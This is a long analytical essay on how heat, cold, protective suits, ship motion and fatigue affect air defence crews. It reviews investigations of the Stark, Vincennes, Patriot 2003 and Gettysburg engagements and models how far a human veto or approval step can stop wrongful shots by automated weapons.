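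Heat usually causes only modest losses in performance for someone sitting still. In Malcolm, Cooper and colleagues' *Passive Heat Exposure Alters Perception and Executive Function* (2018), 41 men responded more slowly after resting for an hour at about 39.6 °C. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Physiological and Neural Changes Underlying Cognitive Performance*, a randomised trial, found that two hours of heat slowed responses by 2.9% on the Stroop test, in which people must ignore a misleading word. A slowdown of that size would add only 0.2 seconds to the 6.6 seconds that expert aircrew took to decide whether to fire.

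The experiment closest to a command post found even less harm from heat. Schilder, de Weijer and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Heat Stress Affects Decision-Making, but not Situational Awareness and Executive Functioning*, gave 68 service members two military scenarios on a desktop simulator and heated only the high-stress group. Situation awareness did not differ between the groups. The heated group made better decisions than the other group in the second scenario, which Schilder and colleagues attribute mainly to learning. They suspect the heat was too mild to do harm.

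Deployed crews may also cope better than laboratory volunteers because the body adapts to heat over days. Few of the experiments Hancock and colleagues collected had acclimatised their participants, but Erez and colleagues consider it uncertain whether acclimatisation protects thinking as well as the body. Skill may also help. *The Impact of Environmental Stress on Cognitive Performance*, a systematic review of 124 studies, found that how much performance drops depends partly on how familiar a person is with the task.

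### Sealed suits

Chemical protective suits trap sweat, so moderate heat can become dangerous even for someone at a desk. Fine and Kobrick (1985), in *Effect of Heat and Chemical Protective Clothing on Cognitive Performance*, tested this on work similar to an air defence crew's. They trained soldiers for two weeks in the tasks of artillery fire-direction teams and radio operators. The soldiers decoded radio messages, calculated corrections for artillery fire and plotted targets on a map, checking each target against a changing list of no-fire zones. During radio work, they received 25 messages an hour and had to ignore five of them.

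Twenty men then worked for seven hours on each of four days. On two days they wore ordinary uniform at 21 °C. On the other two they wore the full suit, with mask, hood and gloves, once at 12.8 °C and once at 32.8 °C with 61% humidity.

In ordinary uniform, the soldiers performed steadily all day. In the suit and the heat, they performed well at first but deteriorated markedly after four to five hours. By the seventh hour, their error rates on the radio tasks were 17 to 23 percentage points above those in the control conditions. Nearly all the extra errors were omissions, where a soldier missed part of a message or left something out of the translation. An air defence operator making the same kind of error would overlook a report or leave a check unfinished.

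Two men had to leave the heat early for medical reasons, and Fine and Kobrick scored them as missing everything from then on. They were a tenth of the group, so they could account for almost ten of the extra percentage points if both were absent for the whole final hour. The figures therefore exaggerate how badly the remaining soldiers did. The scoring is still reasonable as a measure of what a unit can accomplish, because a crew of three that loses its tactical control officer to heat loses that officer's judgement entirely.

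Soldiers could set their own pace in the map task, and in the heat they worked more slowly but with almost the same accuracy. During the sixth hour, soldiers in the suit plotted 10.7 targets in the heat, compared with 17.6 in cool air. On the radio tasks the messages kept coming, so they could not slow down without leaving something out. An incoming missile also sets the pace, so a suited operator who has 8.6 seconds for a check cannot take twice as long to keep it accurate.

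Cool air and rest can prevent much of the harm. *The influence of rest break frequency and duration on physical performance* simulated mining work by having people walk for three hours in heat and protective equipment. They took breaks in an air-conditioned room and drank cold water. Their average core temperature stayed below 38.5 °C, and they showed no loss on a complex mental task. But a crew under chemical threat may have no clean, cool place to take off its masks.

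### Cold and polar service

Cold can distract people, but a mild chill can also make them more alert. Falla, Micarelli and colleagues (2021) reviewed 18 experiments in *The Effect of Cold Exposure on Cognitive Performance in Healthy Adults* and found some impairment in 15. Ten of the 18 put people in cold water, so their results have little relevance to console work. The other eight used cold air, and six of those found impairment.

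Cold had mixed effects on attention. Thirteen men sustained their attention less well at −5 °C, but eight people at 2 °C did no worse than usual on a visual vigilance task, and ten men at 10 °C showed no loss on their first day. Most of these volunteers wore light clothing such as shorts and T-shirts, which an operator in a cold shelter would not. Six men in padded military uniform were slower on the Stroop test after half an hour at −10 °C, but not on a choice reaction test.

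Hancock and colleagues found that performance fell by 0.78 standard deviations below about 11 °C, or 0.56 without two outliers. In milder cold, an apparent improvement disappeared once they removed the outliers. Numb hands may be a more immediate problem. At 12.8 °C, some soldiers in Fine and Kobrick's study complained of cold, painful hands and had difficulty writing, despite wearing gloves.

Crews in the far north also face isolation and months of little daylight. The United States operates missile-warning radars in Greenland and Alaska, but the best evidence comes from Antarctica. Sletten, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter*, followed 51 people at three Australian stations for about six months. They tracked each person's body clock by measuring a breakdown product of melatonin, a hormone the body releases at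 night. In 34 of the 50 people with usable sleep records, melatonin sometimes peaked while they were awake. During those periods they slept 6.1 hours on average, compared with 7.3 when sleep and body clock matched. They also did worse on performance tests taken closer to the melatonin peak.

Most of these people worked regular days. A radar crew that keeps watch around the clock would have more trouble, because some of its members must work during the peak every night.

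A polar winter does not always impair thinking. *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol*, which followed a team through a year in Antarctica, found the same average performance in summer and winter, although in midwinter depressed members scored lower on memory and on shifting their attention. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* reports that sleep grew steadily shorter over the year among 63 people at a German station, but not among 17 at a Chinese station. A commander would therefore learn more by watching individuals for depression and broken sleep than by looking at the crew's average.

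### Ship motion, vibration and noise

People become seasick when the inner ear senses movement that the eyes do not see. A combat information centre has no view of the horizon, so the screens and walls look still while the ship heaves. Slow vertical motion, at about one cycle every five seconds, causes the most sickness.

Motion can also make people drowsy and listless without nausea, a condition called sopite syndrome. This may matter more than sickness on a quiet watch, because a supervisor will relieve a vomiting operator but may think a drowsy one is just bored. Some seasickness medicines also cause drowsiness.

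Vibration makes a screen harder to read. When the head moves, a reflex turns the eyes the other way, which steadies the view of a fixed object but not of a screen that shakes along with the viewer. If the shaking is fast enough, small characters blur. Officers in the Navy's TADMUS simulations mixed up track numbers even without vibration. Noise can cause similar mistakes over the headset by masking part of a spoken number.

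It is harder to estimate how much these effects impair an air defence crew than how much heat does. Hancock and colleagues note that there have been more experiments on temperature than on other environmental stressors. Heavy seas also make sea-skimming missiles harder to detect among the radar echoes from the waves, so the operator may have to interpret a less clear picture while the ship pitches and rolls.

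### When stressors combine

Erez and colleagues found no adequately large experiment that tested people under lost sleep alone, heat alone, both and neither. All four conditions are needed to measure how the two stressors combine. Suppose that a rested, comfortable operator misses 5% of events, a tired one 10% and a hot one 8%. An operator who is both tired and hot would miss 13% if the effects add and 16% if they multiply. If the heat helps keep the operator awake, the figure could be lower than 13%.

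Field studies usually impose several stresses at once. Harris Lieberman and colleagues tested soldiers during about 53 hours of simulated combat, with almost no sleep, too little food and water, and temperatures that peaked at around 31 °C. Erez and colleagues report that the soldiers' choice reactions slowed by about 20% and that their vigilance and reasoning also deteriorated. If a whole check also slowed by 20%, the expert aircrew's 6.6 seconds would become 7.9, leaving less than a second of the 8.6. *The fog of war*, a summary of this line of research, describes the deficits as greater than those typical of alcohol intoxication and predicts worse in real combat.

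Heat may have contributed little to that result. In a later simulation by Lieberman's group, people stayed active for about 84 hours with little food, but heat was not a main stressor. Their performance had still declined after about 49 hours and was worse after 73. Nobody can tell how much of the decline in the combat exercise came from each of heat, hunger, thirst and lost sleep. An air defence crew that sits, eats and drinks should decline less than marching soldiers.

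Fine and Kobrick's experiment gives a clearer example of two stressors doing more harm together than apart. In cool air, the suit caused some extra errors early in the day, but by the seventh hour performance was close to normal. Fine and Kobrick did not test heat without suits because, in their earlier unpublished work, men in ordinary uniform had shown no loss on the same tasks at 40.6 °C. Heat and suit together produced the 17 to 23 extra points. This fits a theory that Hancock and Joel Warm proposed in 1989, in which people compensate for stress over a wide range and then fail abruptly when they no longer can. But a suit harms people largely by trapping heat, so the experiment is a poor guide to how heat combines with lost sleep or seasickness.

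One stressor can also partly offset another. Falla and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief cooling improved the performance of sleepy drivers, and Robert Wilkinson found in 1963 that loud noise reduced the effect of a lost night's sleep. A cold draught might help a drowsy operator for a few minutes, but it would not replace the missing sleep. Over a longer deployment, these stressors are more likely to worsen fatigue, because a crew that sleeps in hot tents or rolling bunks comes on watch tired even if the console room is cool and still.

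## What happened when real crews had to decide?

None of the experiments so far tested a crew during a real attack. Official inquiries come closer, because investigators can compare recorded radar data with testimony from the console operators. The best-documented cases are one missed attack and four wrongful engagements.

### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf outside both countries' declared war zones when an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's inquiry, and the Department of the Navy (2018) has released a redacted version of it. A congressional committee also investigated, but the U.S. Naval Institute considers Sharp's inquiry more authoritative because his team cross-examined everyone involved, while the committee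 interviewed only enlisted sailors.

The crew had plenty of warning. Another American ship was reporting the Mirage's position every few minutes. At 20:15 Stark's captain told the tactical action officer, who ran the combat information centre, to watch the aircraft closely.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:01 | An operator begins tracking the Mirage continuously on Stark's own radar. |
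| 21:03 | With the Mirage 43 nautical miles (80 km) away, the operator asks to warn the pilot by radio. The tactical action officer says to wait. |
| 21:05 | At 32.5 nautical miles (60 km), the Mirage turns towards the ship. Nobody notices. |
| 21:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile. The officer sees that it has turned and sends for the captain. |
| 21:08 | The Mirage fires again. The crew radios warnings, and a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers. |
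| 21:09 | Both missiles hit. |

The crew tracked the Mirage on radar throughout but misjudged what it would do next. The tactical action officer assumed it would fly past, and the watch was getting ready to collect data for a routine report. That assumption had some basis. Iraqi aircraft often hunted merchant ships in the Gulf and had flown two such missions that morning, and Navy briefers had rated a deliberate attack on an American warship as unlikely. But the same briefers had warned that a pilot might fire at a ship without finding out whose it was.

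The Exocet is subsonic, and about two minutes passed between the first launch and the first hit. The crew spent that time getting people and equipment into position. Nobody was operating the weapons control console, and the ship's second-in-command was sitting in its chair. The technician who operated a fire-control radar and the close-in gun had gone to the toilet. A lookout saw the missile but at first reported it as a surface contact. His later warning of an inbound missile reached the bridge and a sailor in the combat information centre, but not the officer in charge there.

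Some equipment was faulty, including the automatic tracker for the air search radar, but several weapons were available. The close-in gun stayed in standby, the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire, and the crew fired nothing. Sharp mainly blamed the officers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, he found serious failures of command, accused the captain of "laxness", and concluded that the ship could have defended itself if the crew had used its systems properly.

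### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

After the attack on Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement that stressed they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The rules encouraged captains to fire on less evidence. Less than fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died.

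The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, describes how the crew of the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship heeled sharply in a hard turn at 30 knots. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft, and the airliner took off from there 27 minutes late.

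| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles (87 km) | A new aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas | Treats it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | 40 (74 km) | A civilian IFF code | Hears a report that it is an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 (52 km) | Aircraft keeps closing | Tells headquarters it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away |
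| 06:52 | 20 (37 km) | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 (about 29 km) | Still climbing | An operator soon reports a descent, and the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 (15 km) at impact | 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The F-14 label came from one brief IFF reply in a military code. An operator had pointed the IFF receiver's search window at the Bandar Abbas area, and it stayed there as the airliner flew on. Layers of air near the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner's transponder sent only a civilian code. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat information centre challenged the label.

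The reported descent is harder to explain. When the airliner was within about 15 nautical miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, began reporting that it was descending and gaining speed. The ship's tapes show that the airliner climbed continuously from take-off, and his own console would have displayed the correct height. Three others supported his account, but they may have heard it from him. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the report on without checking his own console, later explaining that he "had no reason to doubt them". The captain's large shared screens could not show height in real time.

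A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist attributed the coordinator's error to fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story misperceives evidence that contradicts it. Their diagnosis fits the expectation effects found in experiments, but they made it after the event, and no one could test it. Later analysts have proposed a more ordinary cause. The airliner's track number changed early in the flight, and the system reassigned the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Someone who asked for the old number would have received that aircraft's height instead of the airliner's. Officers made similar mistakes in the Navy's later TADMUS simulations.

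The captain had known about the aircraft for about four minutes when he decided, and had heard the false report that it was descending only 20 to 30 seconds before. Senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much that report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought one more fact would probably not have settled the matter, since an unidentified aircraft was still approaching a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings. He recommended dropping the censure, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

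Crist's argument is stronger. The captain had already held fire at 20 nautical miles, against his adviser's request, because the ship had detected no radar emissions that suggested an attack. This suggests that new evidence could still influence him, and a correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have done so again.

The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner from about 18 miles away. Its commander, David Carlson, later wrote in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat. He was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying towards his ship. Still, the comparison suggests that a crew could have looked at the available data without concluding that an attack was under way.

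Aegis's data were correct, so this was not a case of people trusting a faulty computer. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types, but he recommended improving its displays so officers could find vital information quickly. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, summarises a 1992 thesis that looked beyond stress to the organisation and setting in which the crew worked.

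The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. Crowe described the aircraft as fast, diving and outside the civilian air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty later found that it had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor. First accounts of more recent shootings deserve caution for the same reason.

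### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), received no answer and fired in self-defence.

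In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

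The board also found that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew would have risked losing its radar and possibly their lives by waiting.

After this, the Army tried to keep people in control by leaving launchers on standby. On 2 April a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile approaching. Paul Scharre, who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer then ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were available. The interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

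Accounts differ on where the false track came from. Hawley writes that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself. Scharre describes a phantom missile, probably caused by interference between radars, and says the interceptors found the fighter nearby when they began searching for a target. In either case, the standby rule did not give the crew a veto, because preparing the system to fire caused it to fire.

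The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published its findings on Patriot in 2005. It criticised the poor performance of the military IFF system, which exercises had already exposed. It also found that air defence units shared too little information, leaving a Patriot battery "very much alone", and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully or probably successfully.

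Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 friendly sorties. But there were roughly 4,500 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile, so even rare errors made up a large share of its engagements, as with the 99% accurate classifier in the earlier example.

Hawley puts more of the blame on how the Army prepared its soldiers. Testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught crews to deal with it. Soldiers rehearsed set drills and learned to trust the computer, and experienced operators often moved on to other jobs. On Hawley's account, the crews largely did what they had been trained to do, although their behaviour resembles automation bias.

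The Board and Hawley largely agree on the facts but emphasise different remedies. Better IFF and communications would have given the crews evidence they lacked. More expert crews might have questioned the computer without that evidence, but would still have had very little time to find out whether they were right.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

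The strike group had bombed Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. American ships and aircraft had shot down several drones and a cruise missile, according to Fortune (2024). Gettysburg's crew therefore had good reason to expect more, and they mistook the returning jets for cruise missiles.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship's IFF system had failed repeatedly and in several ways, but the people on watch did not know it was faulty that night. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch had taken over while the jets were returning. The jets appeared to these operators as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown they were friendly.

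An unreliable IFF system is much more dangerous when the crew thinks it works. Suppose, using invented figures, that one unknown track in 50 is hostile, that attackers never give a friendly reply, and that a working system receives replies from 95% of friendly aircraft. When no reply comes, the chance that the track is hostile rises from 2% to 29%. If a fault makes the system display replies from only 20% of friendly aircraft, the chance rises to just 2.5%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat the missing reply as strong evidence of an attack, even though it is almost meaningless.

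Other safeguards had weakened. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead had problems with its radar. Commanders had switched some strike jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

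The cruiser was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew had not helped to plan that night's strikes. A strike group official told investigators that the ships had never had a proper chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

The command structure was also slow to react after the first shot. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire. TWZ reports that some calls to stop went ignored or unheard. Only an immediate order could have prevented the second shot, which came within about a minute of the first, but the longer delay left the third jet in danger.

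The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They held him responsible because he could have understood and reduced many of the risks. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors did not challenge their superiors strongly enough).

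The captain's judgement is only part of the explanation. A Navy officer told TWZ that the software problem affecting IFF was present across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency.

### Flight 752 and the fighters lost in 2026

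On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had moved its mobile launcher without realigning it, so the bearings on its display were wrong by about 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but it therefore seemed to be coming from a different direction.

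The crew failed to contact its command post and fired without permission. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Iran was investigating its own forces. Canadian experts who reviewed the case considered its explanation incomplete but found no evidence that anyone had planned the shooting. Iran had left its airspace open to civilian flights on a night when it expected an American attack.

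We can learn less about crews at consoles from two recent losses because fighter pilots probably fired the missiles. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait while the country was under Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which can mean ground batteries or fighters. New Lines Magazine, however, reported that a Patriot was generally suspected.

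Sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* instead suspected that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the F-15s. A former pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says that a single pilot responding to Iranian drones may have fired all three missiles. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported that Iranian pilots later claimed their own raid had caused the confusion, but they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

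On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Gordon (2026), in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*, reports that the other aircraft was believed to be another F-16 and that both were defending ships against missiles and drones. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that a full investigation is under way.

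### Slow aircraft and the fear of fast missiles

| Case | What the target was | What the crew took it for | How the shot came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | A fighter about to attack | A fighter passing by | Nobody fired |
| Vincennes | A climbing airliner | A diving F-14 | The captain ordered it |
| Patriot, 23 March | A Tornado returning to base | An anti-radiation missile | The crew accepted the computer's label |
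| Patriot, 2 April | A Navy F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | The system fired when the launchers became ready |
| Gettysburg | F/A-18s about to land | Cruise missiles | The captain ordered it |

None of these targets was a supersonic or hypersonic missile. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, or 195 metres per second, and would have taken a minute and a half to reach Vincennes from 10 nautical miles away. A Mach 3 sea-skimming missile covers a longer distance, from the horizon to the ship, in 27 seconds. But the captain was thinking about the missiles an F-14 might launch, and believed the aircraft was already close enough to launch them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado likewise had only as much time to decide as they would have had against a real anti-radiation missile.

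Expecting a fast weapon can therefore rush a crew even when the object on the screen is slow. Faster missiles will make this worse, because crews will have to identify uncertain tracks sooner in case one is a missile. An object's actual speed can also help crews identify it. A jet slowing to land flies well below the speed of most anti-ship cruise missiles, although an operator has to notice the difference and trust the reading.

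The five cases fit the experiments on expectation better than those on the vigilance decrement. In each case, someone was watching the track, but the crew misjudged what it was or what it would do. Stark's crew had seen many Iraqi aircraft pass without attacking American ships, while the other crews had recently faced attacks or been warned of them. But investigators who look for a mistaken belief in a crew's testimony will usually find one, and the inquiries can't show how often similar expectations lead crews to the right answer.

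Commanders also responded to mistaken shootdowns in ways that raised the risk of missing real threats, and vice versa. The Air Force did the former when it restricted Patriot's fire in 2003. The rules issued after the attack on the Stark made a captain less likely to wait before firing, although nobody can prove that they caused the Vincennes shootdown.

The consequences for the captains may have influenced later crews too. Stark's captain left the Navy after failing to fire, while Crowe concluded that the captain of Vincennes had done what his country expected of him. But Gettysburg's captain received most of the blame for firing. An officer who studied only the first two cases would have learned that waiting was riskier for a career than firing.

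### Faulty equipment or faulty judgement?

With a working IFF system, Gettysburg would probably not have fired. An IFF reply from the Tornado might also have saved it, although Patriot crews can engage a track classified as a missile without first establishing whose it is. Better judgement might have prevented both shootings, but the crews would have had to make up for evidence that the equipment failed to provide.

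Equipment explains less in the two Gulf cases. Vincennes had accurate data on the airliner's height, and Stark had enough working weapons and time to defend itself. But the crews' judgement still depended on how others had arranged the work. On Vincennes, for example, an inexperienced officer had taken over coordinating air defence so that a more experienced one could advise the captain. Crist thought this had removed a check on the air defence operators' reports.

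Coordination failed in every case, though not always in the same way. On Stark, a warning did not reach the officer who needed it. The first Patriot battery could barely communicate with its headquarters, and Gettysburg's crew did not know which friendly aircraft were still flying. These failures limit how far laboratory results about individuals can explain a shootdown. Even a perfectly alert and unbiased operator would have had trouble recognising a friendly aircraft that no one had mentioned and the IFF system did not show.

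### The engagements nobody investigates

Investigators choose cases in which something went badly wrong, so their inquiries show how crews fail but not how often. American Homefront Project (2025) called accidental shootdowns rare and dated the last one before Gettysburg to 1988, but it overlooked both Patriot shootdowns. Accidental shootdowns are still rare compared with the number of times crews have had to defend themselves.

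The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation cited by Marine Corps Times. TWZ reports that more than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting. The 200 figure counts attempts, not interceptions, and some of the weapons would have missed anyway. But the Houthis had not hit an American warship by the time of the Gettysburg shooting, so crews had repeatedly judged and engaged real threats in time.

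One wrongful engagement incident in about 200 attacks suggests a rate of 0.5%, but a single case is not enough to establish that rate. If the attacks were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one in 8,000 and one in 36. The number of attacks is also a poor basis for judging how well crews avoid shooting at friendly aircraft, because researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft the crews tracked and how many of those looked threatening.

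A list of results can also hide narrow escapes. CNN reported that in January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's automatic close-in gun destroyed it. This would count as a successful defence, although the missile had got past the ship's longer-range defences. Crews may also come close to firing on a friendly aircraft and stop because someone recognises it. Those decisions would show what prevents wrongful engagements, but navies and armies seldom publish them.

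## Does the power to veto give a person real control?

Someone on the crew could have stopped each of the wrongful shots described above, but nobody did so in time. Fast missiles lead designers towards systems that fire unless a person objects, because these systems don't have to wait for approval when the operator agrees with the machine. But the operator may lack the time or the information to use the veto.

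### Three places for a person's judgement

| Design | When a person judges | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | After the track appears | The system holds fire |
| Veto of each shot | After the track appears | The system fires |
| Pre-set engagement rules | Before the track appears | The system follows the rules |

Real systems mix these designs. Patriot's automatic mode combines pre-set rules with a veto, so the result depends on how well commanders wrote the rules and whether the operator notices a case the rules don't fit.

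A veto system leaves a poor record of what the operator did. If it fires and nobody objects, investigators can't tell from the log whether the operator checked the track and agreed or was looking at something else. A system that requires approval at least records that somebody pressed a button, but it doesn't show whether they checked anything first.

### Consent and exception in experiments

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper ran a simulation in which twelve people controlled one, two or four drones searching for targets. The participants controlled the drones manually, approved the computer's proposals (management by consent), or could veto proposals that it would otherwise carry out (management by exception). The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Approval had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and the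 veto. The experiment is weak evidence about how well people catch errors, because it had only twelve participants and some of them never received wrong advice.

Requiring a person's approval can fail too. In a 2001 experiment by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots had to accept or reject flight changes proposed by an automated system. Some proposals conflicted with the pilots' goals, and the pilots often failed to notice. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, pilots generally preferred to give consent first, but they were more willing to let the automation act first when they were busy or short of time. A missile crew under attack is busy and short of time, but it also makes the kind of decisions that people most want to keep for themselves.

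Cowen and Williams favour approval because it keeps the operator engaged, and they would make it mandatory during testing, training and a weapon's first deployments. They make an exception for situations with almost no time to decide, but don't say how many seconds that is. They also worry that a growing problem can go unnoticed until the automation fails. In their example, an unmanned boat with a fouled propeller keeps its speed by running its engine harder, so the supervisor sees nothing wrong unless the system reports that it is compensating. Their essay offers no data, but the example also applies to a veto, since an operator can't object to a fault that isn't visible.

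### How often would a veto work?

To stop a wrongful engagement, an operator has to complete three steps:

chance of stopping it = chance of noticing × chance of judging rightly × chance of finishing in time

Suppose that an operator notices something wrong in half of all wrongful engagements and, after noticing, judges 80% of them correctly. The time needed follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses like the one in the take-over experiments. Its median is 8 seconds and its spread, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time, is 0.5. About two thirds of checks then take between 5 and 13 seconds. The share that finish within t seconds is:

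share finished = Φ[ln(t ÷ 8) ÷ 0.5]

Φ reverses the function z used earlier, turning a position on the bell curve back into a percentage.

| Veto window | Checks finished in time | Wrongful engagements stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 17% | 7% |
| 8.6 s | 56% | 22% |
| 18 s | 95% | 38% |
| 30 s | over 99% | 40% |

Even with unlimited time, this operator would stop only 40% of wrongful engagements, because the other 60% would go unnoticed or be misjudged. Lengthening the window from 8.6 to 30 seconds almost doubles the chance of stopping a wrongful engagement. Raising the chance of noticing it from 50% to 90% gives the same improvement with the window still at 8.6 seconds.

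The values are illustrative, and no published experiment appears to have measured them for an air defence crew. The model also overstates the operator's chance of stopping the shot in two ways. First, it assumes the operator starts checking as soon as the window opens. If the operator takes 3 seconds to become suspicious, 5.6 seconds remain and the chance of stopping the shot falls to about 10%. Second, it assumes that people judge as accurately in a hurry as when they have time, which the evidence on speed and accuracy contradicts.

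### What mistaken vetoes cost

An operator with the power to veto may also block correct engagements by mistake. Suppose a long campaign includes 1,000 correct engagements and 5 wrong ones, and the operator vetoes 2% of the correct ones. With an 8.6-second window, the operator would save about one aircraft but leave 20 missiles unengaged. With a 30-second window, the operator would save two aircraft and still leave 20 missiles unengaged.

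Some of those missiles would miss or be shot down by another battery, and the aircraft might be an airliner with hundreds of people on board. Even so, the short window is worthwhile only if one wrongful engagement is at least 18 times as bad as one unengaged missile. If the two were equally bad, the window would be worthwhile only if the operator mistakenly vetoed no more than about one in 900 correct engagements.

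The balance changes when wrongful engagements are more common. In Iraq in 2003, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were wrong. An operator with the same abilities and the same 8.6 seconds would, on average, have saved 0.45 aircraft and let through 0.18 missiles, or about two and a half aircraft saved for every missile let through. So the same veto can do more harm than good in a heavy missile attack but be worth having when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

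Requiring approval produces far more missed attacks if the operator finishes each check before approving a shot. Under the same assumptions, 44% of checks are still unfinished after 8.6 seconds, so about 440 of the 1,000 missiles would go unengaged. About two of the five wrongful shots would also not be fired, because time would run out before the operator had judged them. With 30 seconds, only about four missiles would go unengaged because of delay. A crew that saw missiles getting through would probably start approving shots before finishing the check, and its approval would then add little to the computer's recommendation.

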